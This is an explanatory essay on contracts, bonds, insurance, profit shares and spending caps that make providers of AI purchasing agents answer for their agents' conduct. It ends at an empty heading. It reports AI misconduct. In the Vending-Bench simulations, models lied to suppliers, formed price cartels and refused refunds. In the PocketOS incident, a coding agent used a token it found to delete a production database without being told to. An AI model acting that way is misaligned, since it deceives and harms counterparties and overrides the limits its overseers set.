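An insurer that has paid a claim can often take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. This is called subrogation, and the insurer normally cannot use it against its own customer. One reason, given in an opinion published by the West Virginia Judiciary (2023), is that the insurer would have a conflict of interest if it could sue someone it also had a duty to defend. There are exceptions. Minnesota's statutory ban, for example, covers only losses from unintentional acts, according to Simpson Thacher's *Minnesota Supreme Court rules that statutory law prohibiting subrogation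 actions against insureds* (2018).

Who buys the policy therefore matters. If the deploying firm insures itself and the policy does not also cover the provider, the insurer can pay the firm's $1 million loss and then try to recover the money from the provider. The provider still has a reason to be careful, as long as it has assets and has not disclaimed liability. If the provider buys liability insurance, the insurer usually bears the loss.

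Such insurance can improve care or eliminate it. For example, an uninsured provider with assets of $500,000 might save an average of $2,500 a year by spending $2,000 on testing, so it tests. If it buys full cover for a flat premium of $10,000, testing no longer saves it anything, so it stops, and the chance of a fraud doubles. But if the insurer can verify the testing and charges $5,000 to providers that do it, the provider saves $5,000 by spending $2,000. Shavell proves more generally that compulsory full insurance produces the right amount of care if insurers can observe it, and none if they cannot.

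An insurer can observe some kinds of care more easily than others. Shavell contrasts safety devices, which are often easy to verify, with the quality of a utility's staff training. An insurer could similarly check that the purchasing software blocks payments to new bank accounts until a person approves them. Checking whether that person looks at the invoice would be much harder, and the survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that many people would not look.

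Judgment-proof parties have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the provider with $500,000 buys $1 million of cover, half the premium pays for losses it would never have had to bear. In Shavell's model, a party that cares only about average costs buys no cover when its assets are smaller than the possible loss. A deploying firm that wants its provider insured will probably have to require insurance in the contract, as many American states require it of drivers.

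The firm could instead deal only with providers that have enough assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such a rule can be better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe how careful the insured parties are, because it does not weaken qualifying parties' incentive to take care. But it also excludes some parties whose activity would be worth more than the harm it risks. Compulsory insurance can exclude such parties too, since a provider with $5,000 could not afford the $10,000 premium for a full policy, however useful its agent was.

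Insurance against accidents is sensible, but insurance against the provider's own dishonesty would defeat the purpose of the bond. If an insurer refunded the $5,030 forfeit, the provider could steer all 100 orders and keep its $5,000 in commissions.

### The Roman peculium

Another idea is to give the agent a fund of its own. *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* (Heine and Quintavalla, 2023) examines in detail a precedent from Roman slavery. Enslaved people ran many Roman businesses, but outsiders could not sue them and at first could not enforce their contracts against their masters, so a master could keep the profits without being liable for the debts. Outsiders became reluctant to trade on those terms, and the praetors, the magistrates responsible for litigation, gradually allowed several kinds of claim against masters.

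One kind depended on the *peculium*, a sum of money or property that a master entrusted to an enslaved person to manage. It still belonged to the master, but creditors of the business could claim against him only up to its value. This worked much like limited liability in a modern company, so the master didn't have to supervise every deal to protect himself from ruin.

Creditors were not fully protected, because the master could traditionally deduct what the business owed him before anyone else was paid. Suppose the business had a fund of 5,000 coins and owed 3,000 to the master and 4,000 to a merchant. The merchant would get 2,000. A later remedy, for cases where the master knew about the trading, divided the fund in proportion to the debts, so the merchant would get about 2,857. A modern version would need a similar rule to stop an agent's owner from emptying the fund just before a supplier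 claimed on it.

Pagallo proposes a digital peculium, in which a robot or software agent has a portfolio that guarantees its obligations. His example is an assistant that arranges a lecture tour by booking flights and hotel rooms. The hotels could rely on the portfolio for payment, and the owner could lose no more than the portfolio's value, plus perhaps the cost of compulsory insurance. Roman law also let owners limit a business manager's authority by posting a notice, which had to be in front of the shop and in plain letters readable from the ground. Today, an online register could show a supplier the agent's balance and spending limits before it accepted an order.

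This works for debts whose size the other side can see in advance, since a supplier can refuse a $20,000 order from an agent with $5,000. It works poorly for accidents, because limiting the owner's liability to $5,000 creates the problem Shavell describes. Pagallo partly anticipates this when he discusses driverless cars, which can injure people who never agreed to deal with them. He suggests using accident data to set the size of the fund and the amount of compulsory insurance.

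Limited liability may also be wrong for a purchasing agent. Heine and Quintavalla stress that the peculium was only part of the Roman system. A master who expressly appointed someone to run a shop or a ship was liable without limit for business within the scope of that appointment. One Roman jurist defined such a manager as a person appointed to buy or sell, which also describes the purchasing agent. Under the same rule, the deploying firm would have to honour every ordinary purchase in full. Heine and Quintavalla do not regard Roman law as a blueprint, not least because enslaved people were human beings with the full capacities of any other person.

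### Money from investors

AI risk bonds would raise the money from investors, so "bond" here means a loan, not a deposit from the provider. The design copies catastrophe bonds, which have passed losses from natural disasters to capital markets since the 1990s. Investors might place $1 million in escrow for several years. If the agent causes an event defined in the contract, some or all of the money goes to the victims. Otherwise the investors get it back with interest.

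Safer developers are supposed to pay a lower interest rate. Suppose a risk-free investment pays 4% a year and investors care only about their average return. If there is a 1% chance each year that they lose everything, they need a promised rate of about 5.05%. If testing halves that chance, they need about 4.52%. On $1 million, the difference is roughly $5,300 a year, which more than covers the $2,000 of testing. The designers' model assumes that investors dislike risk and so would demand a higher rate. It also implies that a developer can usually borrow more cheaply by disclosing more about its system, because uncertainty makes a very bad outcome seem more likely.

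Victims would not have to worry about the provider or an insurer going bankrupt, since the money would already be in escrow. But every $1 million of protection would tie up $1 million, whereas an insurer can use the same capital to back many unrelated risks.

The provider has the strongest incentive to take care when it sells the bond. If the interest rate then stays fixed, the provider can stop testing and save $2,000 a year at the investors' expense, at least until it needs to sell another bond. Payments that rose after a failed inspection would reduce this problem.

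A more serious problem is that the provider would define the event that triggers payment. The designers expect investors to demand higher interest if the definition is vague or too narrow. Investors may well dislike vagueness, but a narrow definition suits them because they lose their money less often. Victims need a broad definition but have no part in the sale. A deploying firm could insist on suitable wording before hiring the provider, but a stranger injured by the agent would have no chance to do so.

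Investors would also rely on auditors to rate the provider's risk management. If the provider pays the auditors, they have a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies do. Remedies suggested in the design include having a neutral body assign auditors in rotation and barring auditors from selling advice to the firms they rate.

### What insurers offered in 2026

Most insurance for AI losses in 2026 came from ordinary business policies that neither explicitly included nor excluded AI, which can lead to disputes after a loss. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times, cites an estimate by the broker Aon that more than 90% of the AI risks insurers covered were "silent" in this sense.

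Insurers have begun to decide whether they will cover AI agents, partly by excluding AI from existing policies. Verisk, whose standard forms are widely used in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and was considering others for AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that the main form removes cover for injuries, property damage and advertising claims caused by AI from general liability policies. Some insurers also sought approval to exclude every AI-related claim from policies covering directors' decisions and professional errors. The broker Marsh told leading insurers that such exclusions were a backward step and that it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere.

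Cyber insurers moved in the opposite direction, and several of the largest added wording that expressly covers AI, but the amounts can be small. *Infosecurity Magazine* gives the example of a $5 million insurance programme that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim, which would cover half of the loss to the fraudster. If the provider held $500,000 of liability cover and testing halved its premium, testing could still be worthwhile, because the provider would spend $2,000 on it and save $2,500 on the premium.

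Specialist policies offer more. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, sells up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. That is plenty for most purchasing agents, but the largest AI developers want billions. The head of Testudo, a British company that insures AI risks, told the *Journal* that cover on that scale did not exist anywhere. Some insurers also exclude failures that hit many customers at once.

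A few insurance products are designed for AI agents. Catalini reports that ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, has begun selling them with insurance. Cowbell, an American cyber insurer, has announced a policy for small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents, available from January 2027. According to the National Law Review, the policy is designed to cover losses when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces inaccurate or unsafe results. It could cover misdirected transactions and runaway charges for AI use.

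Insurers' conditions can act as a form of supervision. According to the *Journal*, insurers often run simulations to estimate how often a system makes mistakes before they agree to cover it, which amounts to an audit. *Infosecurity Magazine* describes policy renewals as audits of how a firm governs its AI, and suggests that customers ask whether their usage policies, lists of AI tools and risk assessments will affect the price. Simulations are more likely to encourage real care because they measure the agent's behaviour directly, whereas a firm can write a usage policy and then ignore it.

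Even an insured firm may find that its policy does not cover what went wrong. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds, using an access token with too many permissions. Cyber policies are usually written for intrusions, and this case had no intruder. Claiming for a steered purchase could be even harder. The agent would have stayed within its spending limit, obtained any approval it needed and paid a real supplier for goods that arrived, so the deploying firm would have to persuade the insurer that the choice of supplier caused a loss at all.

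## Does a share of the profit align the agent with the principal?

A principal can claim on a bond or an insurance policy only after someone shows what the agent did. A profit share requires no such proof, because the provider's income falls whenever the measured gain falls, even if nobody finds out why. Let s be the provider's share, L the principal's loss from one act of misconduct and g the provider's gain from it. The act costs the provider sL, so it does not pay when

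sL ≥ g, which is the same as s ≥ g/L.

In the example, a steered order costs the principal $100 and earns the provider $50, so the provider's share of the profit must be at least 50% to remove the gain from steering. At 50%, the provider breaks even. At 60%, it loses $10 on every steered order, even if the principal never audits one.

This result holds however many orders there are between reviews. The hundredth steered order costs the provider as much as the first, so a provider whose faulty software has already steered 40 orders still has a reason to fix the fault at once. An all-or-nothing bond gives it little reason to do so.

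The 50% figure depends on how the worse supplier divides the extra $100 it takes from the principal. If several such suppliers compete for the orders, they may offer commissions of $80 or $90, and the share would have to be at least 80% or 90%. The provider must also know how much steering costs the principal. If it believes a steered order costs the principal only $60, it expects to lose $30 from a 50% share and takes the $50 commission. Similarly, in a small simulation without language models, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) found in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* that the principal had to promise higher payments when the agent misjudged the consequences of its actions.

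A smaller share can still reduce the bond the principal needs, because the provider's net gain from each steered order falls to g − sL. The table uses the same 5% audit rate.

| Provider's share | Net gain from one steered order | Forfeit needed per detected order | All-or-nothing bond needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 | $1,000 | $5,030 |
| 20% | $30 | $600 | $3,018 |
| 40% | $10 | $200 | $1,006 |
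| 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

### Selling the business to the agent

Suppose each order placed with the best supplier saves the principal $200 compared with buying without the agent. The principal then gains $20,000 a month if the agent is honest, and $10,000 if it steers every order away from that supplier. Suppose also that the provider would do the work for $2,000 a month.

In the limiting case, the provider keeps the whole gain and pays the principal a fixed $18,000 a month in return. An honest provider still ends up with $2,000, but each steered order now costs it the full $100, so it refuses any smaller commission. It would accept a larger one, but that would no longer hurt the principal, which receives $18,000 either way.

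Economists call this arrangement selling the firm. Sreenivas and Larson (2026) derive it in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* for an agent that decides how much computing to use on a task. With a 100% share, the agent uses the amount that maximises the total gain, and the principal collects that gain through the fixed fee. Sreenivas and Larson add that selling the firm is not always realistic.

A provider that bought the purchasing business would in effect be a wholesaler, promising the month's goods for a fixed total price. It would need enough money to pay the fee in a bad month. The principal would still have to check the goods, because the provider could increase its profit by buying worse ones.

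### Risk and rent

A profit share exposes the provider to events it does not control. *Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström, 1979) analyses contracts with an agent who dislikes risk. The best contract usually has the agent bear some of the risk, because full insurance would remove the agent's incentive to work well and full exposure would make the agent demand compensation for the risk.

A common approximation for the provider's monthly cost of bearing risk is ½rs²σ², where s is the provider's share of the measured gain, σ is the standard deviation of that gain, and r is the provider's aversion to risk. Suppose changes in material prices make σ $6,000, and r is 0.0002 per dollar. A 50% share then costs the provider $900 a month, and a 100% share costs it $3,600. Doubling the share quadruples the cost, which is one reason to give the provider a partial share instead of selling it the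 business.

Holmström also shows that any extra signal can improve a contract if it carries information about the agent's conduct beyond what the outcome reveals. In the example, an index of material prices would help by distinguishing a bad market from a bad choice of supplier. If adjusting for the index cut σ to $2,000, the risk in a 50% share would cost only $100 a month. A provider with many customers can also average out the risks specific to each one, but a general rise in prices would affect them all.

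Rent, meaning pay above what the provider would accept for the work, is likely to cost the principal more. A 50% share of $20,000 pays the provider $10,000 a month for work it would do for $2,000. The principal could recover the other $8,000 by charging a fixed fee if the provider were able to pay it. If the provider has limited liability, meaning it never has to pay the principal, the best the principal can do is apply the share only to gains above a threshold.

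The threshold cannot be very high. If the provider receives half of any gain above $16,000, honest work earns it the $2,000 it requires. But once it has steered 40 orders, the gain has fallen to $16,000 and its share is zero, so it loses nothing by steering the other 60. Steering all 100 earns it $5,000. The principal therefore has to lower the threshold to $10,000, where honest work also earns $5,000. Without audits or a deposit, no other formula would cost the principal less, because the provider can always earn $5,000 in commissions even if the principal pays it nothing.

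The rent is therefore $3,000 a month. If the provider deposited $3,000 to cover its share of a bad month, the principal could return to the $16,000 threshold and pay no rent. That deposit is a bond, but the principal takes money from it according to the measured gain, without having to prove that the agent steered anything.

### Sharing gains but not losses

A provider that shares gains but not losses also has a reason to gamble. Jensen and Meckling describe the same incentive in firms financed mainly by debt, whose owners keep most of the gains from a risky project while lenders bear most of the losses.

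Suppose the purchasing agent can either buy materials as needed, for a guaranteed gain of $10,000 this month, or prepay an untested supplier for a large stock. Prepaying has an even chance of gaining $30,000 or losing $20,000, for an average gain of only $5,000. The provider's share of the profit is 50%.

| Average result | Buy as needed | Prepay for a large stock |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | $10,000 | $5,000 |
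| Provider's income if it shares gains and losses | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Provider's income if it shares only gains | $5,000 | $7,500 |
| Principal's income if the provider shares only gains | $5,000 | −$2,500 |

Reducing the share does not remove the temptation. If the provider received 5% of any gains and bore none of the losses, it would earn $500 from the safe choice and an average of $750 from the gamble. A deposit does help. If the provider bears half of any loss, up to a deposit of $5,000, it earns an average of $5,000 from the gamble, the same as from the safe choice. With a slightly larger deposit, it earns more from the safe choice.

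Settling the share once a year would also help, because losses in bad months would then offset gains in good ones. Under monthly settlement, a provider that gambled every month would earn $90,000 a year on average, against $60,000 for playing safe. Under annual settlement, the gambler's average falls to about $36,000. A longer period increases the principal's exposure to steering, however, so the principal might review purchases monthly but pay the share annually. A provider whose account stands at zero at the start of December may still be tempted to gamble, because it faces the original choice again with nothing to lose.

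### Effort moves to what the principal measures

All these calculations assume that the measured gain includes everything the principal cares about. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, examine the case where it does not. In a simple version of their model, an agent divides its effort between two tasks, and the cost to the agent depends only on its total effort. If the principal pays for results on one task and cannot measure the other, the agent puts all its effort into the first. With a fixed wage, the agent has no reason to favour either task, so it will divide its effort as the principal asks, as long as it does not mind doing some work.

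Holmström and Milgrom conclude that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract of this type includes no performance pay. This holds even when the agent is indifferent to risk, so the objection is separate from the one about making the agent bear risk.

The purchasing agent has a similar choice between price, which appears in this month's accounts, and durability, which does not. Suppose a supplier offers valves for $40 less per order than the usual ones, but early failures will cost the principal $90 per order next year. If the provider gets 50% of this month's savings, it earns an extra $20 each time the agent chooses the cheaper valves. Over 100 orders, the measured gain is $4,000, of which the provider receives $2,000. The principal keeps the other $2,000 but loses $9,000 next year.

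No supplier has paid a commission here, so an audit for commissions would find nothing. The profit share created the problem, since under a flat fee the provider would have had no reason to prefer the worse valves. Even a 5% share would lead the provider to prefer them, because it would still earn $2 more per order.

The principal could hold back the provider's share until it knows how the goods have performed. With the $90 included, a provider with a 50% share would lose $25 on each order of the cheaper valves. But honest providers would then wait a year for their money, and the parties would have to agree on whether a valve failed because of poor quality or because someone misused it.

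Holmström and Milgrom discuss another remedy, redesigning the job to separate tasks that are easy to measure from those that are not. For example, one of the principal's engineers could specify the valves while the agent looked only for the lowest price. This reduces the harm a strong incentive can do, but it also stops the agent from finding a better type of valve.

### Contracts designed for language models

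Charging by the token itself strongly rewards something easily measured. Sreenivas and Larson point out that it gives a provider reason to make answers longer than necessary, or to use a cheaper model than the customer expects. They study a contract that instead pays the agent a share of the value of accurate answers. The agent is a business that picks a language model and a token budget, and the principal can't see either choice.

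In their model, accuracy rises with the number of tokens x but levels off, following M(1 − e^(−kx)), where M is the highest accuracy the AI model can reach and k is how quickly accuracy approaches that limit. With a cost of c per token, the agent does no work unless its share exceeds τ = c/(Mk). If only one AI model is available, the principal does best by offering the agent a share of √τ. Offering more would improve the answers, but the improvement would be worth less than the extra pay.

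An agent that can use two models switches from the cheaper to the better one when its share of the profit passes a threshold. Sreenivas and Larson estimated the accuracy curves of two small Llama models from Meta on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The 1-billion-parameter model levelled off at 50% accuracy and the 3-billion-parameter model at 82%. Assuming that the larger model cost four times as much per token, they predicted that the agent would switch at a share of 36.7%.

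Their curves imply that accuracy jumps sharply at the threshold where the agent switches to the larger model. Raising the agent's share from 14% to just below the threshold increases accuracy only from about 43% to 47%, because the agent keeps using the small model. Just above the threshold, accuracy is about 70%. If only the larger model were available, the principal would do best to pay about 23%. But an agent with a choice would use the smaller model at that share, so the principal does best to pay about 37%.

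With the same figures, most of what the principal gives up is rent. If accuracy is worth $1 a percentage point, the ideal arrangement would produce about $62 after computing costs. At a 37% share, the principal receives about $45 and the agent makes a profit of about $14, which is the rent. The remaining $3 or so is lost because the agent spends too little on computing.

To test the predictions, Sreenivas and Larson trained simple learning programs, not the Llama models themselves, to choose between the models and set the token budget. In each of 2,000 rounds, a program received a random share, tried a model and a budget on 16 questions, and learned from the resulting profit. It learned to switch to the larger Llama model at a share of 40.9%, fairly close to the prediction. A second program, which set the share for the principal from 21 options, also came close to the theoretical best.

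In some cases no share was enough to make the program switch models. For a choice between the smaller Llama model and a DeepSeek model, the predicted threshold on MATH was 133%, and the program always used Llama. Sreenivas and Larson also told three larger language models to make the choices so as to maximise profit. These models chose the better option more often as the share rose, but they switched less sharply than the program did and set token budgets that were too small.

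The experiment shows that a simple program can find the profitable choice, but not whether a deployed model would respond to pay without such training or instructions. The principal's job was also unusually easy because it could check every answer against a known solution at no cost. A principal whose agent makes purchases rarely knows what the best available offer was.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the cost of checking. Under its contracts, the principal first runs a cheap, rough test. The contract fixes in advance which results lead the principal to pay for a better test and what the provider receives in each case.

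Their first design uses answers to 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' responses. The provider can secretly use any of three OpenAI models, the most expensive being GPT-4o. The cheap test checks whether an answer is longer than 250 characters. In the second test, a human compares the answer with one from another model. A long answer earns the provider $0.03 without a second test. A short one goes to the human judge and earns $0.47 if it wins and nothing if it loses. This makes GPT-4o the provider's most profitable choice. If a winning answer is worth $2, the user gains an average of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract without the optional second test.

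The second design pays for fixing software bugs and uses data on 500 of them. The first test is a small set of automated checks, and the second is a large set. When checks are cheap, the best contract calls for the large set only if the code passes every check in the small one. When checks cost more, it calls for the large set only if the code fails every check in the small one, and when they are expensive enough, it never does. For these data, the best combination was three checks, followed in some cases by 17 more. Saig and colleagues calculated these results from benchmark records and did not pay any provider, so the results do not show how providers would respond.

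A similar contract could suit the purchasing agent. Suppose the principal can compare each price with an index for almost nothing, and that 10% of honest orders but 60% of steered ones look expensive. Auditing only the expensive-looking orders would catch 60% of steered orders and take about ten audits in an honest month, at a cost of $300. Catching the same proportion with random audits would take 60 audits, at a cost of $1,800. But a provider that learned the rule could steer orders towards poor goods at normal prices.

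In theory, a principal could make random inspections ever rarer by offering ever larger prizes for passing them. It could offer a provider $10 for passing an inspection that is certain to happen, or $1,000 for passing one that has a 1% chance of happening. A provider that cares only about average income would value the two offers equally, but the second needs a hundredth as many inspections. Saig and colleagues regard such contracts as impractical, since no principal has an unlimited budget and most providers would dislike the gamble. One of their solutions is a rule that an inspection may reduce the provider's pay but never increase it.

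### Telling an agent to make money

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has studied what models do when their goal is profit. In its Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, trying to finish with the largest balance possible. In a separate arena version, several models run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares recent models from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and xAI (Grok).

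| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods without paying for them |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

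Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context window or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

The models in the arena could write to their "management", which acknowledged every message but never intervened, according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of tests published in July. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself. When Opus 5 matched that price, Sol complained to management and asked for Opus 5 to be penalised.

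The goal alone does not explain this conduct, since models with the same goal behaved differently. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models and did not repeat their other deceptive practices, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. It also earned less, but that may be because it had to condense its memory more often rather than because it was more honest. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Claude Fable 5 returned to deceptive negotiation and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

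The models were told to maximise a balance, but neither they nor the companies that supplied them received any of the simulated money. The companies charged for computing, at about $104 per simulated year for GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $810 for GPT-6 Astra, regardless of the final balance. The simulation therefore gives evidence about how models pursue a stated goal, but not about how they or their providers would respond to a share of the profit.

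A real profit share would give the provider a reason to discourage conduct that costs the principal money, but much of the misconduct in Vending-Bench harmed suppliers, customers and competitors. If a purchasing agent invented a rival quotation and saved $40 on an order, a provider with a 50% share and the principal would each gain $20. Neither would have a financial reason to stop the deception unless the supplier found out.

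## How much authority should an agent hold between reviews?

Bonds and profit shares change what a provider gains or loses from its agent's conduct, but they leave the agent free to act. A principal can also limit what the agent can do. Limits contain the damage whatever its cause, but they also block some useful orders, so the principal has to decide how strict to make them.

### Delegation without payments

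Economists, including Bengt Holmström in his 1984 theory of delegation, have studied how much authority a principal should give an agent it cannot influence with money. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) consider an agent that is better informed than the principal but biased. The principal can only commit to a set of permitted decisions, from which the agent picks its favourite. If the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's, the best set is an interval, meaning a range with no gaps.

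Suppose the firm needs between 0 and 1,000 valves this month, with every quantity equally likely, and only the agent learns how many. The supplier pays the agent's provider a volume bonus, so the agent prefers to order 100 more than the firm needs. Measured in thousands of valves, the right order θ is uniform on [0, 1], and the agent prefers θ + b, where b is 0.1. An order of y costs the firm (y − θ)², so a large error is much worse than a small one.

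With complete freedom, the agent always orders 100 too many and the firm's loss is b², or 0.0100. If the firm ignores the agent and always orders 500 valves, it loses 0.0833 on average. With a cap of c, the agent orders θ + b if that is below c, and c otherwise. The expected loss is then

b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The expected loss is smallest when c = 1 − b, where it equals b² − 4b³/3. For a bias of 100 valves, the best cap is 900 valves and the expected loss is about 0.0087.

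The cap matters only when the firm needs more than 800 valves. Without it, the agent would then always order 100 too many. With it, the agent orders 900, which is never off by more than 100. That is 50 too many if the firm needs 850 and 50 too few if it needs 950. An order of 900 is also the firm's best guess, because all it can infer from an order at the cap is that it needs between 800 and 1,000.

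| Agent's bias | Expected loss with no limit | Best cap | Expected loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 valves | 0.0025 | 950 | 0.0023 |
| 100 valves | 0.0100 | 900 | 0.0087 |
| 250 valves | 0.0625 | 750 | 0.0417 |
| 400 valves | 0.1600 | 600 | 0.0747 |
| 500 valves | 0.2500 | 500 | 0.0833 |

In the last row, the agent would always order at least 500 valves without the cap, so the cap acts as a fixed order of exactly 500. At any larger bias, the firm should make the decision itself. When the bias is small, a cap saves little because it doesn't change most orders.

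The firm must also keep its promise not to change orders below the cap. If the agent orders 600 valves, the firm can work out that it needs only 500 and will be tempted to cut the order, but the agent would then learn to ask for 700. Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, study principals that can only partly bind themselves in this way. They find that when the agent's bias is small, giving it freedom up to a threshold is the best rule for any smooth distribution of needs. The firm can keep its promise more easily if its purchasing software accepts every order below the cap.

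To set the cap, the firm must know which way the agent is biased, roughly how strongly, and how many valves the firm might need. Overestimating the bias can lead the firm to set a cap that is worse than none. If the true bias is 100 valves, this is true of any cap below 800. A firm that believed the bias was 300 would set the cap at 700 and raise its expected loss to about 0.0153.

In these figures, an order that is 100 valves too large counts as no worse than one that is 100 too small. A firm that mainly fears fraud, where the loss comes from spending too much, should set a lower cap.

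### The authority that a bond can support

A firm that already holds a bond can use it to work out the cap. The bond calculation earlier gave the deposit needed for a certain number of orders, and the same condition gives the number of orders that a certain deposit can support. With a $50 commission and a 5% chance of an audit, steering does not pay as long as

50k ≤ B(1 − 0.95ᵏ)

for every number of steered orders k up to the cap. With a $2,000 bond, a provider that steers 32 orders earns $1,600 and loses $1,613 on average. If it steers 33, it earns $1,650 and loses $1,632. The bond therefore supports at most 32 purchases between reviews.

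| Bond | Most purchases between reviews | Most the principal can lose to steering |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 | $100 |
| $1,500 | 18 | $1,800 |
| $2,000 | 32 | $3,200 |
| $3,000 | 56 | $5,600 |
| $4,000 | 78 | $7,800 |
| $5,030 | 100 | $10,000 |

The allowance should renew only after the principal finishes a review. If it renews automatically every ten days and the principal misses a review, the agent can place 64 orders while the same $2,000 is at stake. Steering all of them would earn the provider $3,200.

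A cap on the number of orders also doesn't limit their size. Suppose an ordinary order costs $1,000, so the commission is 5%. One order for $32,000 would pay the provider $1,600, but with a 5% chance of an audit, the provider would risk only $100 of the bond on average. To correct this, the principal can give every $1,000 of an order its own 5% chance of triggering an audit. A $2,000 order then has a 9.75% chance of an audit, and a $32,000 order has an 81% chance. With this rule, the bond supports $32,000 of spending however the agent divides it into orders.

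The same limit also reduces losses unrelated to commissions. In the earlier insurance example, the agent had a 1% chance each year of paying $1 million to a fraudster. If the agent can spend only $32,000 before the next review, the average loss falls from $10,000 a year to $320. Testing that costs $2,000 a year is then no longer worthwhile, and a provider with $32,000 could compensate the firm in full.

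### Splitting orders and accounts

A spending limit is easy to evade if it applies separately to each order, account or supplier. If a person must approve every order above $1,000, the agent can buy $9,000 of goods without approval by placing ten orders of $900. If it has three company cards with a limit of $32,000 each, it can spend $96,000.

Dakota, a vendor of payment software, explains in its documentation that if each approved payee has its own budget, adding a payee increases the total that the agent can spend, even if the existing budgets stay the same. Its software therefore requires an overall ceiling, on either spending or the number of payments in a period, before anyone can add a payee. Swapping one payee for another counts as an addition, because the new payee starts with its full budget.

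The remedy is a single running total that covers every card, account and supplier. This is harder to build than a limit on each order, because the software has to track earlier payments and handle orders that arrive together. If $32,000 remains and the agent submits two orders for $20,000 at the same moment, each would pass if checked alone. The software must reserve the money for one before it checks the other.

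### Suppliers, expiry dates and approvals

A list of permitted suppliers can prevent steering altogether if none of them pays commissions, but it gives no protection against a listed supplier that does. It also stops the agent from using a cheaper newcomer, though the principal can reduce this problem by letting the agent propose additions. Checking a new supplier once for $30 is cheaper than checking each of its orders. The list should identify each supplier's bank account as well as its name, or a fraudster posing as an approved supplier could still receive the money.

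Authority should also expire on a set date unless the principal renews it. If a review is missed, the agent then has to stop buying, which is inconvenient but safe. Without an expiry date, it could keep buying for another month.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes authority that shrinks gradually. Tests measure how well an agent obeys constraints, resists false information and adjusts its behaviour under pressure, and the lowest of the three scores determines its budget. The scores decay over time, so the agent must pass new tests to keep the same budget. It also faces random tests in between. For example, if an agent scored 0.90, its budget required 0.80 and its score decayed by 1% a day, it would drop to a smaller budget after about 12 days.

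Baxi proves that an agent's exposure can never exceed its budget, but this follows directly from a rule that forbids the agent to accept contracts beyond that budget. It is less clear whether the tests predict how an agent will handle real money. They are largely dialogues and exercises that Baxi designed, including ethical dilemmas and traps with invented facts, and a model could do well on them and still favour a supplier.

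Human approval suits rare, large orders. Suppose checking an order costs $30 in staff time, and the firm loses the full price of one order in a hundred because of a mistake. The check then pays for itself only on orders above $3,000. A much lower threshold would also send the approver a stream of routine requests. Most coding-agent users surveyed by Wu and colleagues often approved some type of action without looking closely, so many of those checks might catch nothing.

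### Access and the chance to undo mistakes

Agents also need limits on the tools they can use. These limits often depend on access tokens, the digital keys that let software operate a service. The deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, shows the danger of giving a token far more access than its purpose requires.

According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April 2026 it was working on a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Cursor found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the live database. PocketOS's founder, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, wrote that the firm had created the token to add and remove web domains. Railway had not warned the firm that the token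 could also delete data.

Railway's own version of events is broadly the same. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Railway offered narrower tokens, including some restricted to a single project, but did not make the differences obvious. The easiest route produced a token with access to the customer's whole account. The agent deleted a database without being told to, treating the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else.

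Railway already delayed deletions for 48 hours when a person requested them through its website, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway recovered PocketOS's data by 27 April, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports, and then extended the delay to the programming interface. A token that could only edit domains would have prevented the deletion, and the delay would have given PocketOS two days to cancel it.

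A delay works less well against steering, because nobody notices a steered order straight away. If the principal reviews purchases once a month, a 48-hour cancellation period will have ended for almost all of them. A 45-day right of return would be more useful, because a principal who found one steered order in a month-end audit would still have about two weeks to check the oldest orders and return any that were steered.

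### Payment mandates

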